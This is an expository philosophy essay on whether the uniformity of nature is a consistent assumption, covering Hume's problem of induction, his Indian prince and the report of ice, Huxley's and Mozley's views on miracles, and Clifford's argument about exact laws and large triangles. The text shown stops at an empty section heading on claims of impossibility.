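# Is the uniformity of nature a consistent assumption? The dispute and its bearing on unprecedented events

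## What it means to call nature uniform

The uniformity of nature is the assumption that what people have not observed resembles what they have. Someone who expects a new loaf of bread to nourish him because similar loaves did relies on this assumption. So does an astronomer who computes an eclipse for the next century, or a geologist who explains an ancient valley by the action of present-day rivers. Philosophers call reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones induction, and they have long disagreed about what, if anything, justifies it. The disagreement matters most for unprecedented events, which are events of a kind absent from the record people use to judge them. For example, the engineers of a bridge that has never failed must still decide what its long record implies about a possible collapse.

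Some hold that the assumption of uniformity is consistent and that nobody can reason without it. Others object that its strictest form undermines itself, because those who assume it treat the regularities we know as if they were complete.

### Moderate and perfect uniformity

A regularity is a pattern that has held in the cases observed so far. The "uniformity of nature" can mean either of two assumptions. Moderate uniformity is the assumption that many observed regularities extend, at least approximately, to some unobserved cases. Perfect uniformity is the assumption that nature follows exact laws, without exception, at all times and places.

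The classic texts contain both a stricter and a looser wording. David Hume, the Scottish philosopher who gave the problem its best-known form, wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that if reason guided our inferences from experience, it would have to suppose that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Henderson quotes this sentence in *The Problem of Induction* (2018) when she introduces what she calls the Uniformity Principle. Nine years later, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his first *Enquiry*, Hume wrote more loosely that our conclusions from experience suppose a future "conformable to the past". Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction* (2002), takes the looser wording to be about evidence: whoever infers from past to future treats past instances as counting in favour of similar instances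 to come. On that reading, the future need not match the past exactly, and occasional exceptions are no objection. Millican remarks, however, that the 1739 sentence could turn inductive inferences into strict proofs only if it were made so specific that it would be plainly false, since even careful inductions sometimes fail.

In *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell defines belief in the uniformity of nature as the belief that everything that happens is an instance of some general law without exceptions. He knew that everyday rules have exceptions. For example, unsupported bodies in air fall, but balloons rise. He argued that the laws of motion and gravitation explain both, so scientists can hope to replace a rule that has exceptions with a deeper one that has none.

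In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases "of a certain description", and that the only difficulty is finding the description. Mill's own example, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, shows how large that difficulty is. Europeans took the whiteness of swans for a uniformity of nature for some fifty centuries before they met black ones. The black swans do not refute Mill's principle, because he can answer that "swan" was the wrong description for predicting colour. But a principle that can survive any exception in this way does not help anyone predict which regularity will hold.

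### Hume's argument of 1748

Hume begins by dividing what people can know or investigate into relations of ideas and matters of fact. We can establish relations of ideas by thought alone. For example, three times five equals half of thirty whatever the world contains. But we can deny any matter of fact without contradiction. The claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow is intelligible, even if we don't believe it.

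Hume argues that we rely on cause and effect to form beliefs about matters of fact beyond our senses and memory. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him, which he takes to be an effect of the friend's being there. Only experience teaches us which effects follow which causes, because we cannot discover an effect merely by inspecting its cause. Adam, with perfect faculties but no experience, could not have inferred from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Someone who sees one billiard ball roll towards another for the first time can conceive a hundred outcomes as easily as the usual one.

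Experience, though, is always of particular objects at particular times. A man knows from experience that the loaves he has eaten nourished him. To conclude that the next loaf will nourish him, he has to assume that what he has not observed resembles what he has. Hume then asks what argument could support this assumption, and he allows only two kinds.

A demonstration that nature is uniform, like a proof in geometry, would have to show that the opposite is contradictory. Hume gives the examples of a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire, and of trees that flourish in December and decay in June. Anyone can clearly conceive these things, so a change in the course of nature implies no contradiction, and no demonstration can rule it out.

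The remaining arguments appeal to experience. Someone who infers that nature will be uniform tomorrow because it has been uniform up to now must assume that what has held so far will go on holding, which is what he set out to prove. Hume calls this "going in a circle". Mill thought he could avoid the circle. He wrote that although we may have no experience of what is future, we have plenty of experience of what *was* future, since days that were once future have arrived and turned out much like the days before them. Russell rightly objects that those are past futures, and the question was whether future futures will resemble them.

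Hume concluded that we infer the unobserved from the observed through custom, a habit of mind that repetition produces, and not through any process of reasoning. He did not advise anyone to give up the habit. He wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

Scholars still disagree about how much Hume's argument establishes. Henderson identifies an important premise near its end, that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Some recent commentators deny that Hume drew the sceptical conclusion, while Millican thinks his doubts were genuine. Millican also finds a gap in the argument, because Hume never considers whether the mathematics of probability could justify induction without relying on experience. Proving that the next loaf will *probably* nourish would not require showing that a poisonous loaf is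 a contradiction, so Hume's example of salty snow does not rule out such a proof.

The snow example is enough to settle the question of consistency. If nature can change its course without contradiction, it can also keep its course without contradiction, even perfectly and forever. Hume likewise says that denying the sun will rise tomorrow involves no more contradiction than affirming it. It is therefore consistent to assume either that nature is uniform or that it is not. Proving that one of these assumptions is consistent shows only that it might be true, which gives it no advantage over the other.

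### Contradiction, circularity and self-undermining

Perfect uniformity involves no contradiction, so any fault it has must be of another kind. People often confuse three faults that each undermine something different.

- A claim is *self-contradictory* if it entails both a statement and its denial: "This swan is white all over and has one black wing."
- An argument is *circular* if it assumes what it should prove: "The past is a reliable guide to the future, because it always has been."
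- A claim is *self-undermining* if it removes the grounds on which anyone would have to accept it, though it may be consistent: "Memory is never reliable; I remember it failing me every time."

A circular argument gives no independent reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Only self-contradiction guarantees that a claim is false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circular argument in 1953. The first lists its conclusion among its premises, which makes it worthless as support, while the second merely uses the rule whose reliability it is meant to establish. "Induction has mostly worked, so it will probably work again" is of the second kind, and some philosophers have defended it on that ground.

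The counter-inductivist, who always expects the opposite of what has usually happened, poses a problem for this defence. His predictions have mostly failed, so by his own rule they will succeed next time, and he can justify his practice with the same kind of circular argument as everyone else. The encyclopedia article replies that we may trust a rule of inference until someone produces a specific reason to doubt it, and that counter-induction's record of failure clearly gives such a reason. This reply is sensible for people who already learn from experience, but it will not persuade the counter-inductivist, who takes past failure as a sign of future success.

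Self-undermining is the hardest of these faults to establish. Hume gives an example in the *Treatise*. A careful reasoner remembers that his judgement is fallible and slightly lowers his confidence in a belief. But the judgement by which he lowered it is also fallible, so he must correct again, and so on without end, until there remains "nothing of the original probability". If Hume were right, anyone who followed the rule of allowing for his own fallibility would lose every belief he had, including his belief in the rule. But endless reductions need not add up to a total loss. Subtracting a quarter from a whole, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on for ever, still leaves half. Whether the reasoner's confidence vanishes depends on how fast the corrections shrink, and Hume gives no reason why they should not shrink fast enough to leave some of it.

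### What a doubter has to assume

Philosophers who call uniformity indispensable have meant several things by that. Russell held that we must either accept the principle of induction for its "intrinsic evidence" or give up every justification for our expectations, including the expectation that we shall fall if we step off the roof. P. F. Strawson, writing in 1952, thought that reasoning inductively is part of what we mean by being rational about matters of fact. Hans Reichenbach treated induction more like a wager. If the frequency of an outcome settles towards some limit in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the frequency observed so far will eventually come as close to that limit as he likes. If the frequency never settles, no other method would have found a limit either.

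These are good reasons for using induction, but none of them shows that it will keep working. Strawson explicitly held that whether induction is rational is a matter of meaning, but that whether it will keep working depends on what the universe is like.

In *The (Non-)Problem of Induction* (2018), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues against the doubter instead. He observes that lacking a justification for believing in uniformity does not give someone a justification for denying it. "The patterns seen so far hold nowhere else" is also a claim about the unobserved, so Hume's problem applies to it in full. The claim is also odd, because it makes the observed part of the world extremely unlike all the rest, while expecting some uniformity requires no such special status for what we happen to have seen. Vinding concludes that some uniformity is much more likely than none. A strict Humean could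 fairly object that experience alone does not support weighing the two hypotheses this way.

Vinding's other, more distinctive argument is that anyone who raises a doubt about uniformity must assume that words will keep their meanings from one moment to the next, and that there will be a next moment at all. Vinding does not mention memory, but a sceptic must also rely on it to keep hold of his premises while he draws his conclusion, and Frank Ramsey noted in 1926 that we can examine the reliability of memory only by using memory. So a person who denies that any regularity extends to anything unobserved relies on several such extensions to say so, which makes the denial self-undermining, though still consistent.

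Hume foresaw this type of reply. "My practice, you say, refutes my doubts", he writes, and he answers that his critic has mistaken the question. As an agent he is satisfied, but as a philosopher he still wants to know the foundation of the inference. His answer has force, because a claim is not made true by the fact that nobody can coherently doubt it. Vinding claims only that this fact "arguably gives us some reason" for belief. Vinding's argument does rule out asserting total disorder as a reasoned position, but Hume never asserted total disorder.

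To argue against uniformity, a doubter needs his words to keep roughly the same meanings for as long as the argument lasts. This stability need not be exact, since meanings drift over centuries without invalidating arguments, and it need not be permanent or universal. Someone who denies only *perfect* uniformity can therefore state, remember and defend his view consistently. He claims that some law has an exception somewhere, at some time. Perhaps a stone once hung in the air for a second on a distant planet. His reasoning does not depend on how that stone behaved, so Vinding's argument does not refute him. The argument supports only moderate uniformity, as Vinding concedes with the phrase "at least some degree", and it does not identify which regularities will last. For example, the word "bread" could keep its meaning tomorrow even if bread stopped nourishing us.

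The case against perfect uniformity is that anyone who asserts it claims more than is known. Kant had already observed that a rule learned by induction carries the unstated proviso that no exception has been found so far. Although Russell defined uniformity in the perfect sense, he granted that even if some exceptionless law covers a case, we can never be sure that we have found that law and not one with exceptions. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had made a related point about laws that are exact as far as any experiment can show. When we extend a known regularity beyond the evidence by imagining an exact, exceptionless law, we idealise the regularity without adding any observations.

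Whether this makes perfect uniformity self-undermining depends on how a person uses the assumption. He can consistently say that exact laws exist, even if perhaps nobody has yet written one down. But he undermines his own argument if he says that nature is perfectly uniform, concludes that *this* regularity must hold everywhere, and cites past experience as his ground. Past experience includes many regularities that people wrongly took to be complete, such as the whiteness of swans, so it also gives him reason to doubt that this one is complete.

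Even perfect uniformity, if someone could establish it, would not rule out surprises. Russell notes that a large body could strike the earth and stop its rotation, and the sun would then fail to rise without any law of motion being broken. He also describes a chicken whose owner has fed it every day of its life and who one day wrings its neck. This is unprecedented for the chicken, though the farmer has done it many times. The same holds for Hume's Indian prince, who had never seen water freeze and refused to believe in frost. The chicken and the prince each expected an unbroken record to continue, and in each case one can ask how much of that expectation the record justified and how much went beyond it.

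## Hume's Indian prince and the report of ice

Hume discusses the Indian prince in *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of the first *Enquiry*, which asks how far testimony can make us believe something unlike anything we have seen. The prince has lived all his life in a hot country, where water is always liquid, and he refuses to believe reports that frost turns it hard in colder countries. Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly", even though the reports were true and his conclusion was false.

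In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman traces the prince to John Locke's king of Siam, who heard from a Dutch ambassador that water could grow hard enough to carry an elephant. The 1748 edition of Hume's essay did not mention the prince. Hume added him in 1750, after reading the manuscript of a book by Philip Skelton that implicitly criticised the omission. He then wrote a further note, which reached the printer so late that it appeared on the last page.

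Hume needed the addition because the case threatens his main argument. He wanted to show that testimony cannot establish a miracle, such as a dead man's return to life, because all past experience counts against it. But all of the prince's past experience seems to count against ice. If the argument rules out testimony about the dead man, it seems to rule out testimony about ice too, and then the prince could never learn about ice from anyone who had seen it.

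### What Hume means by a proof

Hume's rule is that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. Where past experience has been mixed, he counts the instances on each side and subtracts the smaller number from the larger. A hundred instances against fifty leave him with a doubtful expectation, and a hundred against one with a fairly strong one. Hume calls this kind of evidence a probability. Where every instance has gone the same way, there is nothing to subtract, and Hume calls the evidence a proof, though it is much weaker than a demonstration.

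Testimony gets its weight in the same way. Hume thinks our only reason to trust witnesses is that we have usually found that their reports match the facts. So when a reliable witness reports something very unusual, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of the kind of thing he reports, and each weakens the other as evidence.

Hume defines a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature. Since these laws rest on experience without exception, and "a uniform experience amounts to a proof", he concludes that there is full proof against every miracle. Lead hanging unsupported in the air would be a miracle, and so would a dead man coming to life, because nobody has observed either "in any age or country". The sudden death of a man who seems healthy is not a miracle, because people have often seen that happen.

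Even a full proof can be outweighed. Hume allows that the testimony for a miracle might, taken by itself, also amount to a proof. In that case of "proof against proof", the stronger would prevail, with its force reduced by the weaker. He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event it reports.

In a letter that Earman quotes, Hume claims that his proof against miracles "implies no doubt", and adds that there are degrees of proof, so that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because no testimony could count against uniform experience if it left no doubt at all. Critics from Hume's contemporary Richard Price to Earman have pressed this point with the mathematics of probability. Hume's rule for weighing proofs only makes sense if at least a little doubt remains, so it is fairest to read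 him as saying that uniform experience makes an exception very hard to believe, not that it makes one impossible.

Hume uses two imaginary reports to show how his rule should be applied. In the first, all authors in all languages agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers find the same tradition in every country. Hume thinks philosophers ought to accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes. In the second, all historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on that date, lay buried for a month, and then returned and governed for three years. Hume would not have "the least inclination" to believe this. He would conclude that her death was a pretence, however hard it would have been to deceive the whole court.

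Nobody has experienced either the long darkness or the queen's return from the dead, so the lack of precedent cannot explain why Hume treats them differently. He appeals instead to analogy: we see many things in nature decay, and a long darkness would resemble these, whereas we never see the dead return and often see people lie. The comparison is less straightforward than he suggests, because he also gives the darkness witnesses from every country and the queen's return only historians of England. But he clearly thought that testimony can sometimes establish an unprecedented event.

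### Contrary to experience, or only beyond it

Hume treats ice more like the darkness than like the queen's return. He says the effects of frost were not contrary to the prince's experience, though they were not "conformable to it", because the prince had seen a great deal of water in warm weather and none in cold. Hume's note makes the same point about the people of Sumatra, who had never seen water in Muscovy in winter and so could not be sure what would happen to it there. Cold weather puts water in a new situation, and the result of a new experiment is always uncertain. A miracle, by contrast, goes against what people have always seen when "all the circumstances are the same". The prince was therefore right to demand strong testimony for ice, but he would have been wrong to call it a miracle.

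The prince would have had trouble drawing this distinction. Everything he has seen fits both the generalisation that water is always liquid and the generalisation that water is liquid in warm weather. Ice is contrary to the first but falls outside the second. Since he has never seen water in the cold, his observations do not favour either generalisation, and he cannot tell from them whether ice is contrary to his experience or only beyond it. We can tell because we already know that whether water freezes depends on temperature.

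Earman objects to the suggestion that the prince should have limited his conclusions to the circumstances he had observed, because no two cases share all their circumstances. If the prince may conclude nothing about water at temperatures he has never experienced, by the same reasoning he may conclude nothing about water next year, or in a river he has never visited. He would then learn nothing from experience. He needs to know which circumstances are relevant, and he can find that out only by more induction.

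Hume's note also seems to replace the prince's own experience with the experience of mankind as a whole. People in Muscovy have seen ice, so ice is not contrary to what mankind has observed. But the prince can learn this only from reports, and he is trying to decide whether to believe them. Earman adds that if our species arose in the hot climate of Africa, there was a time when all human experience of water was like the prince's. If someone had reported ice then, Hume's rule would have given everyone alive a full proof against it.

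Earman points out that the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled, which gives him some reason to suspect that temperature affects whether a substance is liquid. Hume thought analogy counted against freezing, because water stays fluid until it reaches the freezing point and then changes "in a moment". He was right that the change gives little warning, since a man who watched water cool from forty degrees to twenty would see nothing to suggest what happens at zero. But molten tin also stays liquid until it reaches a definite temperature, so the suddenness of freezing is no reason to reject the analogy.

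With analogies like these the prince can draw a rough version of Hume's distinction. Temperature affects metals and vapours, and he has observed water only within a narrow range of temperatures, so he has little evidence about how it behaves in the cold. If he had seen water stay liquid through many hard winters, a report of ice would deserve much more suspicion. The difference between an event contrary to experience and one merely beyond it then becomes a matter of degree, but Hume needed a sharp line to class miracles as contrary to experience. Analogies are also easy to find. Earman remarks that anyone who compares ice with hardened metal has to answer someone who compares a resurrection with recovery from a near-death state.

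### Huxley's charge of self-contradiction

The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley agreed with Hume that anyone who reports a break in the order of nature must produce evidence stronger than the evidence for that order. In *Hume*, he calls this argument "irrefragable", but he thinks Hume spoiled it by defining a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature.

1. Nature is everything that happens, "the totality of events past, present, and to come".
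2. We know the laws of nature only by observing what happens.
3. If a piece of lead hung unsupported in the air, that would be one of the things that happen, and so a part of nature.
4. It would show that we had stated the law wrongly or incompletely, and no law of nature would have been violated.
5. A "violation of the laws of nature" could therefore never occur, and the definition is self-contradictory.

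Huxley says that a scientist who saw the lead hang unsupported in the air would look for the conditions under which this happened, then correct his "unduly narrow conception" of the laws of nature. If a dead man came to life, scientists would likewise learn that their laws rested on incomplete knowledge, even if long and uniform experience supported them. Calling an expectation a law of nature does not make it more probable than the observations behind it do.

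Huxley then uses Hume's own principle against him. Hume had argued that nobody can demonstrate the uniformity of nature, because we can conceive a change in its course without contradiction. Yet he calls a resurrection a miracle because nobody has ever observed one. Huxley takes this to mean that what has never happened can never happen without violating a law of nature, which he calls absurd. He concludes that no conceivable event, however extraordinary, is impossible.

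This second criticism is unfair to Hume. He says there is a proof against a resurrection, but his proofs are arguments from experience that stronger evidence can defeat, so he is not saying that a resurrection is impossible. He concedes that there may be "violations of the usual course of nature" which human testimony could prove, though he doubts that history contains any. He can consistently hold that experience gives us very strong reason to believe that the dead stay dead, even though nobody can demonstrate it.

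The charge of self-contradiction depends on what we mean by a law. If a law is a statement that is true of every case without exception, then anyone who says "it is a law that unsupported lead falls, and this piece did not fall" contradicts himself. But he can consistently assert either half alone, so the contradiction is no objection to uniformity itself. We also can't learn from it how lead behaves, only that we must give up the law as we stated it if a piece of lead ever does hang in the air.

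On another reading, a law is a regularity so well supported that people presume it has no exceptions. Earman thinks this is the most straightforward way to read Hume on ice. A violation is then a counterexample, which refutes the presumption but does not contradict anything people have observed. "Violation" may be a misleading word for a counterexample, but Hume's definition is consistent on this reading.

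Huxley accepts the uniformity of nature. He calls the belief that the chain of causes and effects has never been broken, and never will be, "one of the strongest and most justifiable of human convictions". He objects only to treating the laws people have written down so far as nature's complete and final order. The prince would make that mistake if he declared that ice violates the law that water is liquid.

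Sir Edmund Beckett, a defender of the New Testament miracles, complained in *A Review of Hume and Huxley on Miracles* (1883) that Huxley's first step begs the question. He points out that people who argue about miracles use "nature" to mean the regular working of physical causes, and ask whether anything ever has another cause. If "nature" means everything that happens, nothing can be supernatural, but only because Huxley has defined the word that way. Beckett adds that Huxley soon returns to the ordinary sense, for example when he says that water might be turned into wine "in the order of nature to-morrow".

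Beckett is right about the definition. A believer in miracles can state the law as "unsupported lead falls unless a supernatural cause holds it up", and lead held in the air by a miracle would not break that law. It would still be hard to show that the cause was supernatural. Huxley remarks that people have experienced so little of time that a day-fly has better grounds for calling a thunderstorm supernatural than they have for saying that any event exceeds the power of natural causes. Beckett answers that the circumstances can show that a cause is supernatural. Earthquakes are natural, but he refuses to believe that one could naturally swallow exactly the offenders Moses had named, as soon as he had named them. He calls an event that is merely rare or unheard of a prodigy, and says that a herd of centaurs found tomorrow would be as natural as horses. Ice was a prodigy in this sense for the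 prince, so Beckett and Huxley could agree about his case even though they disagreed about Moses.

### The horse, the zebra and the centaur

Huxley kept one rule from Hume's essay and called it a canon: the more a reported fact conflicts with previous experience, the more complete the evidence must be before we are justified in believing it. In his example, a man says he saw an animal in Piccadilly. If it was a piebald horse, Huxley believes him at once, because the sight is likely and the man has no reason to lie. If it was a zebra, Huxley wants to know whether the man could recognise one and had a good view. If it was a centaur, Huxley refuses to believe him, even if he is a saint who would die for his belief. Huxley would doubt the man's competence as an observer, but not his honesty.

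Huxley imagines that Johannes Müller, whom he considered the greatest anatomist of his time, had simply stated that he had seen a live centaur. Even then, Huxley would have suspended judgement, because it would still have been more probable that Müller had misinterpreted what he saw. To be convinced, he would need a careful monograph by a highly competent investigator, with drawings and measurements, published where others would immediately expose any mistake or fraud. He still accepts that centaurs are possible, writing that the possibilities of nature "are infinite, and include centaurs".

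Huxley also uses the canon to find the weakest point in a story. He imagines a man whose honest relatives swear that he died, and whose friends and neighbours later meet him alive. This evidence is good, but it supports a resurrection only if the man had really been dead, and ordinary observers are poor judges of that. Huxley would want to know whether anyone had measured the fall in the body's temperature and found the body stiff. Someone might object that the man's revival just when a wonder-worker attended him would be an amazing coincidence. Huxley replies that history contains coincidences just as amazing. In 1842, for example, an earthquake instantly wrecked the defences that a British garrison at Jellalabad had spent three months building, while an Afghan army was only a few miles away. If the Afghans had attacked that morning, they would surely have given God the credit.

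Under the canon, the prince should do much the same as under Hume's verdict, and he does not have to decide first whether ice is contrary to his experience. A first report from strangers is too little evidence. He should ask whether the travellers had handled the ice themselves and whether others who had no contact with them described it in the same way, though he could settle the matter by spending a winter in Muscovy.

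In *The Supernatural and the Miraculous*, the Gifford lecturer A. E. Taylor argues that if belief should depend only on the quality of the testimony, some miracles are better supported than events that historians accept. He says there is better evidence that St Francis received the stigmata than that anyone murdered the princes in the Tower. Taylor infers that Huxley secretly requires stronger testimony for miracles than for ordinary events. Huxley states this requirement openly in his canon, but Taylor is right that the canon depends on giving weight to past experience as well as on the quality of the witnesses. Someone who gave past experience no weight would have no reason to question a man who says he saw a centaur more closely than a man who says he saw a horse.

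### Mozley's doubt and Cassels's answer

The theologian J. B. Mozley tried to defend miracles by removing that weight. His *Eight Lectures on Miracles*, preached at Oxford in 1865, drew a long reply from W. R. Cassels, whose chapter *Reason in Relation to the Order of Nature*, in *Supernatural Religion*, first sets out Mozley's argument. People find miracles hard to believe because miracles are unlike the order of nature. The strength of this objection depends on our grounds for believing in that order, and Mozley finds none. Repeated events do not prove that a permanent cause is at work, because they show only that a cause has worked so far. He also rejects Mill's argument from past futures, as Russell later did. Mozley calls our belief that the future will resemble the past an "unintelligent impulse", and concludes that a miracle is contrary to our experience but not to reason.

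Mozley was using Hume's doubts about induction to defeat Hume's case against miracles. Cassels replies first that we have to compare beliefs even if none of them is absolutely certain. Every dropped stone that anyone has seen has fallen. Cassels thinks that if someone tells us a stone once rose into the air and stayed there, we must either disbelieve him or treat all past experience as irrelevant. But we could also accept that one stone rose, if the evidence were good enough, and still expect the next one to fall.

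Cassels's second reply is stronger. Mozley needs miracles to be exceptions to the order of nature, since otherwise they would not be signs of anything supernatural. But if ten million repetitions give us no reason to expect another, we have no reason to be surprised when something different happens, or to call it an exception. Cassels's example is walking on water. If we cannot reasonably deny that we may all walk on the sea next week, a report that someone once did so is no longer remarkable. If we can reasonably deny it, past experience gives us reasons to do so, and these also count against the old report.

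Mozley's argument therefore undermines itself, though it involves no contradiction. It removes the grounds for calling a miracle an exception, but also the grounds for believing in one. Hume had pointed out that the authority of witnesses comes from the same experience that assures us of the laws of nature. If past experience gives us no reason to expect stones to fall, it also gives us no reason to believe witnesses who have been honest before.

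Cassels goes too far, however, when he adds that if there is an order of nature, the evidence that it never changes must exceed the evidence for any exception. To recognise an exception, we need only a rule that usually holds, and evidence that a rule usually holds is not evidence that it always does. The prince's neighbours could have argued against ice in the same way, because all the water they had ever seen was liquid. But a few careful, independent reports from Muscovy should have changed their minds.

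Even a more modest version of Mozley's argument would give us no reason to believe any particular report of a strange event. It would say only that our grounds for believing in uniformity are weaker than we suppose, so we should be slower to reject such reports. Suppose the prince had been certain that water stays liquid in the cold, and Mozley persuades him to allow one chance in ten that it does something else. He has to divide that chance among all the other things water might do, such as hardening, thickening like honey, turning to vapour, catching fire, or changing in some way that nobody has imagined. His new doubt gives him no more reason to expect it to harden than to catch fire. The travellers' testimony and the way molten metal behaves as it cools do favour hardening, but they count as evidence only if some uniformity holds. The prince has to assume that people who have told the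 truth before are likely to be telling it now, and that cold may affect water somewhat as it affects tin.

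## Clifford's triangle and the limits of exact laws

The prince needed to assume only that cold affects water somewhat as it affects tin. Many nineteenth-century scientists made the much stronger assumption that nature obeys exact numerical laws everywhere. The mathematician W. K. Clifford asked what justified this assumption in *On the Aims and Instruments of Scientific Thought*, a lecture to the British Association at Brighton in August 1872 (included in his *Lectures and Essays*, 1879). He thought experiments support the laws of physics extremely well within a certain range, and that people mistake this support for knowledge that the laws hold exactly and everywhere.

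Clifford accepted reasoning beyond what we have seen. In his view, a skilled technician uses experience to deal with circumstances he has met before, while a scientific thinker uses it to deal with circumstances he has never met. For example, William Rowan Hamilton knew that a dot looks double through a crystal of Iceland spar, and he knew the physicist Fresnel's explanation. He worked out that through certain crystals, in one particular direction, a dot should look like a continuous circle. Nobody had suspected this, but a Mr Lloyd tried the experiment and saw the circle. All such predictions of unprecedented events suppose that a known regularity holds beyond the cases people have observed, so Clifford wanted to know how far we may suppose it.

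### What it means to call a law exact

Clifford imagines a student who learns that a body falling in a vacuum moves at 32 feet per second after one second and at 64 after two. If the student measures a speed an inch per second too high, either the law or the experiment is wrong. The more carefully he works, the more of the discrepancy he can trace to the experiment. He finds the same with the chemistry of gases, the angles of crystals and the positions of planets, so he concludes that the world follows exact mathematical laws.

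Clifford replies that "exact" has a practical and a theoretical meaning. When a grocer says that a bag holds exactly a pound of sugar, he means that his scales cannot detect any difference between the sugar and his pound weight. A chemist who says the same means that his balance, which is a thousand times more accurate, cannot detect any difference. Suppose we represent the standard pound by a line a foot long and draw the difference between it and the sugar on the same scale. A mathematician who says that the bag holds exactly a pound means that this difference would stay invisible even if we magnified it infinitely.

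The grocer and the chemist can support their claims by weighing, but nobody can support the mathematician's claim that way, because every balance has a smallest difference it can detect. Knowing that a law was exact in the mathematician's sense would amount to making "an infinite observation". Clifford said that such knowledge would differ in kind from any we now have, but he did not say it was impossible.

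He drew a matching distinction about how widely a law holds. A law is *practically universal* if it is more exact than experiment in every case our experiments can reach. It is *theoretically universal* if it is true in all cases. Clifford says that we assume practical universality and find it useful to do so, but that we do not know that any law is theoretically universal.

Clifford argues that an error too small for even a chemist's balance to detect can still matter, because it may be large in cases we cannot reach.

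### The triangle between the stars

Clifford's example comes from geometry, long regarded as the model of exact knowledge. He admits that a century earlier he would not have known how to answer someone who cited as an exact law the rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But Gauss and Lobachevsky had since questioned the foundations of geometry, and Riemann and Helmholtz had extended their work. Clifford concluded that Euclid's assumptions are more exact than experiments can measure for the things and distances we can reach, and that only better experiments can show whether they hold for much larger or smaller ones.

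A globe shows how geometry could mislead people in this way. If someone travels from the North Pole to the equator, goes a quarter of the way round it, and returns to the Pole, his path is a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. For a triangle a mile wide on the same globe, the sum exceeds 180 degrees by only about six thousandths of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The excess is proportional to the area of the triangle:

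$$(\alpha + \beta + \gamma) - 180^\circ \;\propto\; \text{area}.$$

Clifford says that any deviation in space itself must follow nearly the same rule. He asks us to imagine a triangle formed by the shortest lines between three points, each as far from the others as the Sun is from Alpha Centauri. Suppose someone measured its angles so accurately that the error in their sum was less than a sixtieth of a degree. Clifford says he does not know whether the sum would differ from 180 degrees at all, or whether any difference would be less than ten degrees.

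Clifford based the ten degrees on real measurements. Astronomers find the distance of a star with a long thin triangle whose base is the diameter of the earth's orbit and whose tip is the star. He assumed that their observations had confirmed the angle sum of this triangle to within half an arcsecond. His imaginary triangle has roughly a hundred thousand times the area, so the possible error grows by the same factor, to about fourteen degrees. An error of ten degrees was therefore compatible with the best observations of his day.

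He then scaled the error down to a triangle with sides a mile long. This means dividing by "four hundred quadrillions", which in the British usage of the time is 4 × 10²⁶:

$$\frac{10^\circ}{4\times10^{26}} = 2.5\times10^{-26}\ \text{degrees}.$$

No experiment could detect an error of that size. Surveyors could measure mile-wide triangles for a million years, get 180 degrees every time to the limit of their instruments, and still have no evidence about whether the angle sum of the large triangle was off by ten degrees. They would need to measure bigger triangles to find out.

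Surveyors know that the angles of triangles within their reach add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as they can measure. The claim that the angles of every triangle anywhere add up to exactly 180 degrees is an idealised completion of that regularity. It is consistent and might be true, but anyone who offers the surveyors' record as proof of it is mistaking his own addition for something they measured. This mistake is the main fault in arguments from perfect uniformity.

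Clifford's argument also does not support the claim that the angle sum of the large triangle is off by ten degrees, because a measurement that is consistent with an error is not evidence that the error exists.

### Laws that hold only on average

A law may also be inexact because it leaves out small influences. Under Galileo's law, a falling body gains equal speed in equal times, but it gains speed slightly faster as it nears the earth's centre. Once we correct for that, we find that the earth does not pull exactly towards its centre, that its pull shifts as the sea moves, and that the moon, the sun and the planets pull too. A believer in perfect uniformity can accept all this, since each correction replaces one exact law with another. He can say that the true law includes every influence, and that the body follows it exactly.

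The law of gases is harder for Clifford. Under this law, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. He explains this with a single particle flying back and forth between two parallel walls. If the distance between the walls is halved, the particle hits each wall twice as often. The same holds for a vast number of particles flying in every direction, and the pressure of a gas consists of their impacts. The law therefore describes an average. The number of impacts, when they are many and independent, typically varies by about its square root, so a million impacts will be off by about one part in a thousand and a trillion by about one part in a million. The law is extremely accurate because the numbers are so large, but it cannot be mathematically exact.

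A defender of exact laws can answer that each molecule obeys one, even if the gas as a whole does not. Clifford considered this reply. He believed that gas molecules repel each other with a force inversely proportional to the fifth power of the distance between them, which looks like an exact law underneath a statistical one, but he said that nobody knew which form would prevail. By the time his editors reprinted the lecture seven years later, physicists had abandoned the fifth-power law.

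In *The Concept of Physical Law* (2003), the philosopher Norman Swartz distinguishes scientific laws, the working rules that scientists publish, teach and use in explanations, from physical laws, which are truths about the world whether or not anyone has discovered them. Scientists usually arrive at scientific laws by simplifying. They assume, for instance, that friction stays constant, that the walls of a vessel reflect perfectly, or that they can ignore a rise in temperature. Swartz endorses Michael Scriven's 1961 remark that the laws of nature are "virtually all known to be in error", taking it to be about scientific laws, and gives Boyle's law as one example. Yet he believes that physical laws exist, though most are unknown, and that they explain why scientific laws come so close to the truth.

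Someone who agrees with Swartz can believe that nature is perfectly uniform and still have no exact law to rule out a reported event, because the only laws he can state are working approximations.

Clifford thought that assuming exactness too early had already done harm. Naturalists saw that species had not changed in recorded history and concluded that they never had. They drew sharp lines between animals and plants, and between organic and inorganic matter, but later investigators found things that belonged on neither side. Geologists divided the past into distinct periods, each with its own kind of rock laid down all over the sea. Clifford considered this account as far from the truth as any ancient myth of creation.

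### Claims that something is impossible

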